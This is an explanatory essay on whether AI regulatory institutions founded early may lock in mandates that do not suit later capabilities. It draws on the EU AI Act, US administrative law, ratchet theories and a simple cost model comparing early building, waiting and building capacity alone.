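# The risk that institutions built early lock in mandates unsuited to later AI capabilities

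## What the worry about early institutions is

Governments regulate technologies through institutions such as licensing agencies, inspectorates and testing laboratories. Each works under a mandate, the legal instructions that set its purpose, whom and what it covers, and the powers and methods it may use. Governments have begun to write such mandates for artificial intelligence. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and put a new AI Office in charge of part of it. The United States opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. Governments took some of these steps early on purpose, because an agency takes years to become competent and they cannot improvise one in an emergency.

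The worry is that mandates governments write early will stay in force after their assumptions prove wrong, because changing them is slow or difficult. This is usually called lock-in. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that prescriptive mandates "risk freezing early assumptions into law". In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), the law scholars Dickinson and Frazier compare detailed AI statutes to wet cement poured during an earthquake.

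### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Institutions need lead time, the years between deciding to create one and its being able to do its job.
2. People who design an institution early must guess what the technology will become.
3. Their guesses enter the mandate as definitions, thresholds and prescribed tests.
4. Mandates tend to outlast the guesses inside them.
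5. So an institution designed early may do less good than one designed later, and may do harm.

The need for lead time is the best supported of these claims. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) attributes the years of lead time to recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and information-sharing, and drafting powers that are both lawful and flexible. The EU's AI Act, for example, will take seven years to go from proposal to full effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024, most of the rules began to apply in August 2026, and the last will apply in August 2028. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply have run late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April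 and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

The EU's AI Act also shows how much lawmakers have to guess about how AI will develop. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk they posed and had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task. Within three years, the Council and the Parliament had added one. The gap happened to become apparent while the text could still be amended.

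Drafters cannot easily keep their guesses about AI out of a law, because the law has to name what it applies to. Even Caputo (2025), a critic of the current rules, grants in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a rule needs specifics to mean anything.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, reject the choice between acting wrongly now and waiting until it is too late. They argue that it assumes legislators get only one chance, when people made the rules and can change them. But they concede much of the point, writing that governance institutions "tend to privilege stability over revision". The AI Act's record so far supports both the objection and the concession. The Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it meant to revise the Act, and the amendment passed in 2026, before most of the rules had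 begun to apply. The amendment postponed deadlines, simplified some duties and added prohibitions, but it kept the main provisions and the risk-based approach, according to the European Parliament's press release on its June vote (2026).

An outdated mandate can burden the wrong companies or use up scarce staff on the wrong models. It can also produce paperwork that passes for oversight, which Dickinson and Frazier expect wherever a law demands audits that the government lacks the expertise to judge. An early start doesn't automatically lead to these problems, so the conclusion includes a "may". If institutions didn't take time to build (premise 1), governments could simply wait. Because they do, waiting has drawbacks too, and Winter and Bullock, among others, would therefore build staff and testing capacity first and hold back the substantive rules.

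### Assumptions, jurisdiction and methods

"Lock-in" can refer to three separate things, and a mandate may go stale in one of them while the others hold up.

Early laws can lock in assumptions about what is dangerous. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. This compute threshold is a measurable proxy for the danger regulators care about. Caputo pointed out in early 2025 that developers had begun to raise capability another way, by having models reason at length while answering. The Act's phrase about compute "used for training" covers this only under a strained interpretation. Caputo also thought that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might be reaching its limits, but gains from pretraining sped up in 2026. Critics of a mandate also have to guess how AI will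 develop, and a legislature that had rewritten its law around Caputo's forecast would have locked in a new mistake.

Jurisdiction determines who has duties and which body supervises them. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI attaches its duties to "models". Caputo observes that this was a reasonable word when the drafters chose it, but that much of the risk may now come from "systems" and "agents", in which a model is one component among several and can take actions on its own. A regulator that understands the danger well could still lack authority over its source. The code of practice that accompanies the Act is an attempt to patch this gap.

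Methods are the ways an institution tests capability or checks compliance. The evaluation group METR publishes a well-known measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledges, so the group had to build longer ones. By April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) was warning that the time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete, and in November METR put public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR could replace its test because no statute prescribed it. If a 2025 law had written the old tasks into a licensing rule, the strongest models would now all score near the top of the scale, and the regulator would have trouble telling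 them apart.

### The layers of law

How much an early guess about AI capabilities matters depends on which legal instrument contains it. The law on a subject is usually made up of several instruments, which different people can change at very different speeds. The times below are rough estimates for the United States and the European Union.

| Layer | Who can change it | How quickly | AI example |
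|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Usually years, and many statutes wait a decade or more for a second look | The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model |
| Agency rule | The agency, within powers the statute grants | Many months to several years, often with public comment and a lawsuit | The Commission's power to update the 10<sup>25</sup> figure |
| Guidance and codes | The agency, often with outside experts and industry | Weeks to a year or so | The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
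| Budget and staff | The legislature each year, and the agency's head day to day | Quick to cut, slow to build | Engineers who can test a new model |

The power in the second row is an example of delegation, in which a legislature authorises an agency to write or update binding rules. Delegation is the usual way to keep a guess out of the layer that changes most slowly. But the lower layers have less legal force. Following a harmonised European standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act, while following the code of practice does not.

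Layers can also conflict when one that rarely changes copies a number from one that is expected to change. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it scaled the duties of polluted areas to how far they exceeded the ozone standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. That standard was an agency rule, and Congress knew it would change, since the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review it every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and how it was measured. The statutory scale no longer fit the standard, and long litigation followed.

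An executive order is easy to change, so it is unlikely to remain in force decades after its assumptions become outdated, but it may also be revoked after the next election. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the Secretary of Commerce could replace with a better one. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Caputo notes that many of the rules made under it stayed in place until the agencies could complete the process of rescinding them.

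### Collingridge's dilemma, the pacing problem and a further difficulty

The problem of when to control a technology is much older than AI policy. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but doesn't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow", in the words that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Firms have invested in the technology by then, and people have arranged their lives around it. Parson adds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that political constituencies with an interest in the technology's continuation have also formed, and they resist controls.

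Collingridge did not think the situation was hopeless. He defined a decision's "control cost" as the cost of remedying it if it proves mistaken, and advised societies to prefer decisions with low control costs. He distrusted long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, because each makes an error slower to find and more expensive to undo.

The pacing problem, which writers often confuse with Collingridge's dilemma, is that technology changes faster than law. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Larry Downes's version: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". A technology can pose only the dilemma if it develops slowly but its effects are hidden, or only the pacing problem if it develops quickly but its effects are obvious. AI develops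 quickly and its effects are hard to foresee, so it poses both. Where law falls behind, some activities end up under obsolete rules and others under none. Dickinson and Frazier conclude from this that legislators should hold off, because whatever they write will soon be out of date, while Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should start preparing, because they will not be able to catch up later.

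Lock-in adds a problem that neither idea quite covers, which is that the institution can harden as well as the technology in Collingridge's dilemma. A government that acts early despite its ignorance creates an institution whose mandate rests on that ignorance. The institution then becomes harder to change as companies build their compliance around it and staff make careers in it. When better knowledge arrives, the government may have to redirect both the technology and the body it created to control it. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki hints at this when it says that early choices may already have "ossified" into regulation, norms and market positions. Genus and Stirling say that Collingridge can be faulted for paying too little attention to institutions, which they call, after the sociologist Anthony Giddens, "by definition" the most enduring features of modern social life. Collingridge's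 own warning signs fit a regulator rather well, since a licensing agency has a long lead time and specialised staff, and may have laboratories equipped for one kind of test.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AI Act answers the Collingridge dilemma through adaptive mechanisms such as regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies can try out a system before selling it. Regulators should learn something from sandboxes, but sandboxes mainly adapt the product to the rules, and what officials learn does not change the definitions in the statute. Sandboxes also take time to set up, and the deadline for every member state to have one has moved from August 2026 to August 2027.

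Parson replies that the record is better than the dilemma predicts. Since the 1970s, rich democracies have controlled many technological risks well, most often when a new product causes harm in a familiar way. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements", Parson writes, so regulators could foresee what a novel engine or factory would emit. This limits the worry in general, but does little to reduce it for AI, which Parson places among the diffuse, weakly defined technologies whose risks are hardest to manage. Legislators in such fields may define what a law covers so poorly that small advances fall outside it, as happened when research advances got around attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work.

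### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory of this sort can show that lock-in is possible and describe the steps that would lead to it, but it cannot show how often it happens. Case histories can show that those steps occurred somewhere, and a good one can distinguish a mandate that nobody was able to change from one that nobody wanted to change. Studies of many rules can give rates, such as the share of regulations that an agency ever amends, but a count of amendments doesn't show whether an untouched rule is obsolete or sound. Observation of current AI law provides evidence about AI itself, but the law is still new. Most of the AI Act's rules had applied for only about four months by December 2026, which is long enough to find missed deadlines and awkward definitions but far too short to see whether they persist.

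Famous cases cannot show how often early institutions fail. Suppose a historian collects ten agencies whose mandates went badly out of date. Founding an agency of that type early looks reckless if legislatures founded only twelve, but fairly safe if they founded three hundred. The ten histories would read the same either way, because the historian chose them for their failures, and agencies that adjusted without fuss drew less attention. Collingridge's argument had a similar problem. Parson traces the argument mainly to the experience of the 1960s and 1970s, especially with nuclear power and the big sources of air and water pollution, and later decades did not bear out its starkest form.

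Those who favour early regulation pick cases too. Eguiluz and colleagues cite the drug thalidomide, which left more than 10,000 babies with severe abnormalities before the United States required rigorous clinical trials. They also cite aviation, where the chance of a fatal accident fell from about 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years. The thalidomide case shows that late rules can allow great harm. The aviation figures do not separate the effect of regulation from that of better engines and instruments. To compare early institutions with late ones, a researcher would need to know how both fared across a class of technologies, including those for which the government founded no institution.

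## Why mandates are hard to change once set

A mandate can fail to keep up with its subject in three ways. It can freeze, because nobody manages to tighten or loosen it. It can grow steadily stricter, because officials add requirements more readily than they remove them. Or successive governments can keep reversing it, so that nobody can plan around it. Legislatures, agencies, courts, interest groups and fear of blame all affect how mandates change, but they do not all lead to the same failure.

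### Legislatures

In the United States, a bill to amend a statute normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber of Congress, and then past the president. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, because a minority can hold up a vote indefinitely by filibuster. Political scientists call these stages veto points. A poor statute will therefore probably survive unless a large coalition wants the same replacement. Suppose a law sets a compute threshold for AI models, and 40 senators think it too low, 40 think it too high and 20 are content with it. Eighty senators want a change, but an amendment in either direction gets only 40 votes, since everyone else prefers the present figure.

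In *The Impossibility of Legislative Regulatory Reform*, Shapiro tracked bills to change how federal agencies write rules. Congress passed important ones in 1946, 1980 and the mid-1990s, but none in the next quarter-century. The REINS Act, which would have required Congress's approval for new regulations, passed the House in four successive Congresses. It never reached a committee vote in the Senate, even in 2017 and 2018, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency.

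Shapiro's simplest explanation for the bills' failure is the filibuster, but a lack of will could also explain it. The economy was strong, and a party that holds the presidency has little reason to constrain its own president. The same Republican Congress repealed fourteen late Obama-era regulations under a 1996 law that lets the Senate act by simple majority. That fits the filibuster explanation, though undoing an opponent's rules was also more attractive. The bills Shapiro discusses were also partisan fights over agency power, and a technical correction that both parties wanted would probably pass more easily.

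The EU amended its contested AI Act early, but this is only partial evidence against lock-in because the amendment didn't change the Act's basic approach.

Veto points, such as supermajority rules in the legislature, would make it harder for Congress to correct an independent AI agency's mistakes or take back its power. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) nonetheless suggests giving such an agency authority over AI, partly because the same rules would protect it from industry pressure.

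### Agencies

Congress can avoid some amendments by leaving the details to an agency, but the agency then has a long procedure of its own. A major federal rule usually goes through these steps:

1. The agency gathers evidence, drafts a proposal and estimates its costs and benefits. It also has to analyse the effects on small businesses and justify any new paperwork.
2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which is part of the White House, reviews the draft.
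3. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments from the public.
4. The agency answers the significant comments, revises the rule and sends it back to the White House.
5. The agency publishes the final rule and submits it to Congress, which can vote to repeal it.
6. Opponents sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers or gave inadequate reasons.

Legal scholars call the resulting slowdown ossification. Loosening or repealing a rule takes essentially the same steps as adopting one, so ossification should freeze rules in place rather than make them steadily stricter. It should also push agencies towards guidance, which they can issue faster. Ossification would matter less than its critics suppose if agencies revised their rules often and promptly, and researchers have measured how often they do.

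Two recent Supreme Court rulings affect these steps. *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) explains that under *Corner Post* (2024), the six-year limit on many lawsuits against federal rules starts when a rule injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. A shop that opened in 2018 could therefore sue over a Federal Reserve regulation from 2011. This makes old rules easier to challenge, but a court that strikes down an obsolete rule doesn't write a better one. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) expanded the president's control over independent agencies. In *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Susan Dudley thinks the ruling may force those agencies to justify new rules more rigorously, which would slow their rulemaking.

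### Constituencies

In *The Regulatory Ratchet* (2019), the law professor Mark Lee lists the groups that tend to defend a rule once it is in force: those who benefit from it, the lawyers and others who help them claim the benefits, the firms that supply the benefits, and the regulators. Grocers, for example, lobby against cuts to food stamps. Congressional committees can have a stake too, because redrawing an agency's jurisdiction may give a rival committee control over it. The rule's costs are usually spread across many people, few of whom have reason to study it or organise against it. If the rule works badly, Lee expects demands for another rule in addition to it.

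Lee's main example begins with American wage caps in the Second World War. Employers who could not offer higher pay competed for workers by offering health insurance, and Congress exempted most of it from employees' income tax. The exemption remained after the wage controls ended, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 1954. Because employees lost this insurance when they stopped working, it later strengthened the case for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. This is a clear case of a rule outlasting its purpose, but Lee chose health care to illustrate the theory. Airline regulation is a counterexample. Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978 over the objections of most large airlines and their unions, and then closed the agency that had set them.

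Groups that benefit from an existing technology can also tie a mandate to it. The economist Robert Crandall used the term "new source bias" for the tendency of environmental rules to spare existing plants while holding new ones to strict standards. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* describes how producers of high-sulfur coal shaped American air standards to keep out cleaner coal. Callander similarly expects the first successful AI companies to lobby for standards that suit their own approach, and later entrants to copy that approach so that nobody can use the standards against them.

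Lee's theory applies less easily to AI safety rules, because it assumes that costs are spread thinly and benefits are concentrated. Duties on the developers of the most advanced models fall on a few rich companies with lawyers and lobbyists, while the benefits go to the public. By Lee's logic, such duties should erode. Callander describes lawmakers as racing to learn what rules AI needs before the industry becomes strong enough to block them, and notes that the crypto industry was already the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. If Callander is right, an early AI mandate that turns out too weak will be harder to correct than one that turns out too strict.

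### Blame after accidents

The economist Robin Hanson set out a ratchet argument on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2010, after the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He argued that any activity people are free to do will occasionally produce a serious accident. If the government tightens the rules after each accident and never loosens them after a long period without one, the rules will keep getting stricter until they are close to a ban, however rare the accidents are. Hanson used this as a test of consistency. People who support both tightening rules after accidents and never loosening them might as well support much stricter rules today. If they dislike that conclusion, they should be willing to relax rules after years without a serious accident.

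An earlier Overcoming Bias post, *Regulation Ratchet*, suggested that one reason mandates are hard to change is that after a crisis, people overestimate how easily regulators could have foreseen it and feel that somebody must do something. The effect is stronger because the public can readily blame an official who relaxed a rule shortly before an accident, but seldom notices one who kept a useless rule.

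It is reasonable to react more strongly to an accident than to a few years without one. If experts expect one accident in a century and it happens in the fifth year, they have good reason to think they underestimated the danger, whereas five years without an accident would have taught them very little. But fifty years without one should lower their estimate somewhat, and the ratchet argument depends on officials ignoring that evidence.

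The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* accepts Hanson's logic but denies that officials behave this way. Special interests work to weaken rules and sometimes capture the regulator, so that it serves the industry it is supposed to supervise. Some administrations enforce the law less than others. An unchanged rule can also become weaker in effect as technology changes. A second post, *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited*, adds that long periods without a crisis encourage the relaxation of rules. The United States had gone decades without a major depression when Congress repealed parts of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking.

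The history of finance supports this reply. Dagher examined financial booms and crashes as far back as 1720 and found that governments usually weaken regulation and supervision during a boom and tighten them quickly after a crash. Governments also do not always tighten regulation after a disaster. The essay collection *Policy Shock*, which covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses ranging from cosmetic gestures to stricter standards and reorganised agencies.

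Hanson had already conceded that regulation sometimes weakens and that other biases might offset this one, so the two sides mostly disagree about how often the ratchet effect dominates. The effect should be strongest where the public dreads an accident and nobody makes much money from looser rules. Looser rules are very profitable in finance during a boom, and the same is likely to be true in AI, at least until a serious accident. AI rules may well weaken during long quiet periods as a result.

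### Courts

For forty years, American agencies could often update an old mandate by reinterpreting it. The doctrine that allowed this came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The phrase could mean each piece of polluting equipment in a plant or the whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had chosen the whole plant, which let a company avoid a permit for new equipment if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

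The Supreme Court upheld that choice and set a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question, in which case Congress's answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen. The agency could later switch to another permissible reading.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the majority said that even an ambiguous statute has a single best reading. An agency's expertise may help persuade them, but it no longer settles the matter. New technology raises the kind of issue Justice Kagan described in her dissent, one that can arise decades after a law is passed and that "the enacting Congress could not have anticipated".

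An American statute might regulate "models", as the AI Act does, and still be in force after much of the danger has moved to systems and agents. Before 2024, the agency enforcing it could have defended a broader reading as permissible. Now it would have to convince a court that the broader reading was the best one, and if it failed, only Congress could fix the gap.

The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle when an agency claims a very large power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA had relied on a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act for a rule that would have changed how the whole country generates electricity. The Court held that a decision of such economic and political significance required "clear congressional authorization", which the EPA lacked. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency discovers a new power in an old statute, so if an agency leaves a power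 unused until a technology becomes dangerous, they may count its long inaction against it.

Rulings since then have changed the major questions doctrine more than the outcomes of cases. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The majority also noted that no earlier president had found a power to raise revenue in the law. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), Ronald Levin concludes that the doctrine may matter less in future, but an agency that claims a new power under an old statute could still lose on ordinary interpretation.

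The Court has been more willing to uphold powers that Congress grants expressly. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must still respect a delegation when a statute contains one, and words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" can leave an agency some discretion. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court rejected a claim that Congress had delegated too much power over a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Courts are therefore likely to limit changes to an agency's mandate most under old statutes with narrow wording, and least under new ones that expressly let the agency update a definition or a threshold. This account would be wrong if agencies kept winning disputes over new readings of old laws about as often as they did before 2024.

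Stricter reading of statutes can also block deregulation. According to ASAE's *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities and Risks* (2026), a federal court in Maryland used *Loper Bright* against a Trump administration rule on health insurance marketplaces because the statute probably required more protection than the rule provided.

### Reversal, and why the remedies conflict

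Chevron deference had made it easier for agencies to correct an outdated reading of a statute, but also to change a reading for political reasons. Justice Gorsuch's opinion in *Loper Bright*, which Hickman and colleagues reprint, gives the example of broadband internet. The Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations each adopted a different rule under the same statute, and the Biden administration then announced it would change the rule again. By ending Chevron deference, the Court made such reversals harder, but it also made outdated readings harder to correct.

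Presidents can still reverse many policies without reinterpreting a statute. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal two regulations for every new one, and President Biden revoked the order when he took office in 2021. *Trump v. Slaughter* extended presidential control over agencies by overruling a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal without cause. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*, reported that the Court had struck down most of the limits protecting such agencies' independence. A future AI regulator in the United States could therefore have a statute that Congress cannot agree to amend and leaders whom each new president replaces.

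Reversing a policy has economic costs, even for people who like some of the results. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026) uses newspaper coverage to measure surprises in climate policy, including reversals over whether states could set stricter emissions standards. After removing the effect of policy becoming stricter or looser, it finds that a rise in uncertainty caused a significant fall in industrial production. The measure includes other sources of uncertainty, so it does not give the cost of reversals alone.

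The three failures need different remedies, and some of the remedies conflict:

| Failure | Sign of it | Possible remedy | What the remedy may worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Most people involved agree that a rule is obsolete, and it stays in force | Let an agency amend the rule without a new statute | Tightening after accidents, and reversal after elections |
| One-way tightening | Officials keep adding requirements and rarely remove any, even after long safe periods | Require regular reviews that consider removing requirements | Erosion under industry lobbying |
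| Repeated reversal | The rule changes with the party in power, without new evidence | Put the rule in a statute with support from both parties | Freezing |

An agency that could rewrite its testing rules in a month could drop an obsolete AI test almost as soon as its staff noticed the problem. But it could also add a hasty requirement a month after an accident, and a new administration could remove a sound one just as fast.

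## Building early, waiting, or building capacity alone

If legislatures and agencies are slow to correct a poor mandate, a government could reasonably decide not to write one yet. Some scholars would leave AI to the courts in the meantime. Others think waiting would do more harm than a bad mandate, and still others want governments to start hiring and testing now but legislate later. Much of the disagreement is about how long a bad mandate lasts and how much harm occurs before a good one is in place.

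### The option to wait

The argument for waiting comes from finance, where a real option is a company's right, but not obligation, to invest later. If a company cannot recover the cost of a factory, it should build only if it expects more than a small profit, because waiting may show whether demand is real. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, applies this reasoning to AI bills. A legislature that waits can act next year with better information, so a new rule has to be worth more than the flexibility lost by passing it.

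A hypothetical law would cost companies 100, which they could not recover if the legislature repealed it. The law would prevent harm worth either 160 or 60, with equal chances, so passing it now has an expected net benefit of 10. If waiting a year would reveal which figure is right, the legislature could pass the law only if the benefit is 160, for an expected net benefit of 30. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay allows more than 20 of harm.

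Rinehart thinks AI would still be governed while the government waits. The United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection and product recall powers. Rinehart concedes that the government's option to regulate later creates legal uncertainty for companies, which is one reason large companies lobby for federal rules.

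*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats a caution from earlier management research that a chance to decide later is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act, a limited downside and a real decision to make later. AI regulation meets these conditions imperfectly. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023, so Congress may have an option it can seldom use. A legislature can also lock in inaction. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Rinehart's own reasoning counts against such a ban, because an option that nobody can use has no value.

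Environmental economists have studied a similar choice for decades. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* weighs the sunk costs of a regulation, which favour delay, against the lasting benefit of preventing damage, which favours acting early. In an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. AI fits neither case well, because researchers learn about it quickly but it also changes quickly.

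### Leaving it to the courts

Rinehart treats existing law as a fallback, while Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes it the main plan. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot know enough about a new technology to write good rules for it, and that their statutes "ossify guesses into rules". The general law of negligence, fraud, contract and product liability lasts longer because it concerns what people owe each other, whatever tools they use.

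ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law has never required a human author, so it can apply to such a statement without new legislation. According to Dickinson, a chatbot's developer is liable if a defective design produced the statement, or if the developer learned of it, could have corrected it and kept publishing it.

Dickinson's main cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers. It covered people who "exceed authorized access" to certain computers, and a 1996 amendment extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Once most office workers used computers, that phrase could arguably cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

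This is a good example of lock-in, but it does not clearly favour the courts, because lower courts disagreed about the phrase for many years before the Supreme Court settled it. The trouble also came from broad wording, and a narrower definition of hacking would probably have aged better. Dickinson's first recommendation to lawmakers, however, is to prefer general rules.

Dickinson admits that AI will produce cases in which nobody can trace the fault. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that only its sensors detected, and the cause could be its code, its training data or some interaction between its parts. One answer is to change nothing and leave some victims uncompensated, as the law already does after many accidents. That may be tolerable for car crashes, but much less so for a disaster whose damages exceed everything the developer owns. Lawsuits also do not provide a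 government with staff who can test a model before its release.

### Acting before it is too late

Supporters of early rules worry most about irreversible harm. The strictest form of the precautionary principle would ban a risky activity until its developer proved it safe. The EU uses a milder form, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. Some scholars add that even a tiny chance of an unlimited loss, such as human extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that advanced AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so restricting it could risk unlimited loss too. This is a fair answer to the argument from unlimited loss, but it does not refute the milder form of the precautionary principle.

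*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the claim that a country must drop safety rules to win an AI race. On one public leaderboard, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri argues that if leads last only months, a country that gives up oversight for speed gets a brief advantage but a permanent risk. Abiri also wants verifiable constraints in place early, because developers may be unable to recall or modify a sufficiently advanced system once they deploy it.

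Abiri's evidence that regulation need not slow developers is mixed. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months, but most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and increased its funding. Both cases suggest that an experienced, well-staffed regulator causes less delay than a new or underfunded one, but they don't show how much delay regulation causes compared with having none. Abiri also grants that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

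Abiri mentions measures such as mandatory adversarial testing, staged release and benchmarks. Staged release could suit many kinds of AI, but a benchmark written into law could go out of date as quickly as METR's original tasks did.

Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, thinks nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive AI rules, partly because whether to regulate models, systems or companies depends on which technical approach wins. Leicht does not recommend waiting for proof either. Researchers cannot reliably predict the next approach from how companies allocate their computing power, because the same chips serve many purposes. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to observe, but if capability jumps suddenly, they could become visible too late.

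### Capacity first

Winter and Bullock propose to separate the institution from most of its rules. They call this "radical optionality", and it rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to govern it.
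3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock would hold back detailed rules because of the second assumption, and they reject simply waiting because of the fourth. In the meantime, governments would protect whistleblowers, recruit experts, evaluate models, help developers guard against theft, and require companies to report on their most advanced models. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* draws the same distinction for companies, which learn from pilot projects but build no capability by simply waiting. Winter and Bullock also argue that a government without this preparation may eventually regulate anyway, either harshly or incompetently.

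The proposal is "radical" because it would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", on the grounds that even a 5% chance of helping would justify this. The argument is too strong as it stands, because it would justify almost any measure with a small chance of success. Political capital is also limited, and a legislature that uses it on one AI bill has less for the next.

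A more practical difficulty is knowing when to stop preparing and start regulating. Winter and Bullock would regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but on Leicht's account the need may become clear only when it is too late. Leicht supports transparency rules and state capacity as first steps. But a politician who calls AI the riskiest technology in history and then proposes only reporting duties may struggle to build a coalition. If so, governments might build capacity and never pass the rules it was meant to support.

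### A worked model

The invented model below compares the harm from a bad mandate with the harm from a late one. Its numbers are not based on data.

A government that builds early writes a mandate that fits later AI with probability *p*. A mandate that does not fit causes harm *M* a year until somebody corrects it, and the chance of correction each year is *q*. It lasts 1/*q* years on average, so the expected harm from building early is (1 − *p*)*M*/*q*. A government that waits until the danger has arrived is assumed to write a mandate that fits, but it has no institution during the lead time of *L* years. Society suffers harm *H* in each of those years, so the harm from waiting is *HL*.

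Let *p* = 0.5, *M* = 2, *H* = 3 and *L* = 4. Waiting then costs 12. If *q* = 0.1, building early costs 10, so it is the better choice. If *q* = 0.05, building early costs 20, and the government should wait. The two options cost the same at *q* = 1/12, when a bad mandate lasts twelve years on average.

Suppose building capacity alone carries a fifth of the misfit cost, because it involves fewer guesses, and saves three quarters of the lead time. At *q* = 0.05, the misfit cost is 4 and the one remaining year of harm adds 3, for a total of 7.

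| Yearly chance of correction (*q*) | Average life of a bad mandate | Build early | Wait | Capacity alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 | 12 | 3.7 | Build early |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 10 | 12 | 5 | Capacity alone |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 20 | 12 | 7 | Capacity alone |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 50 | 12 | 13 | Wait |

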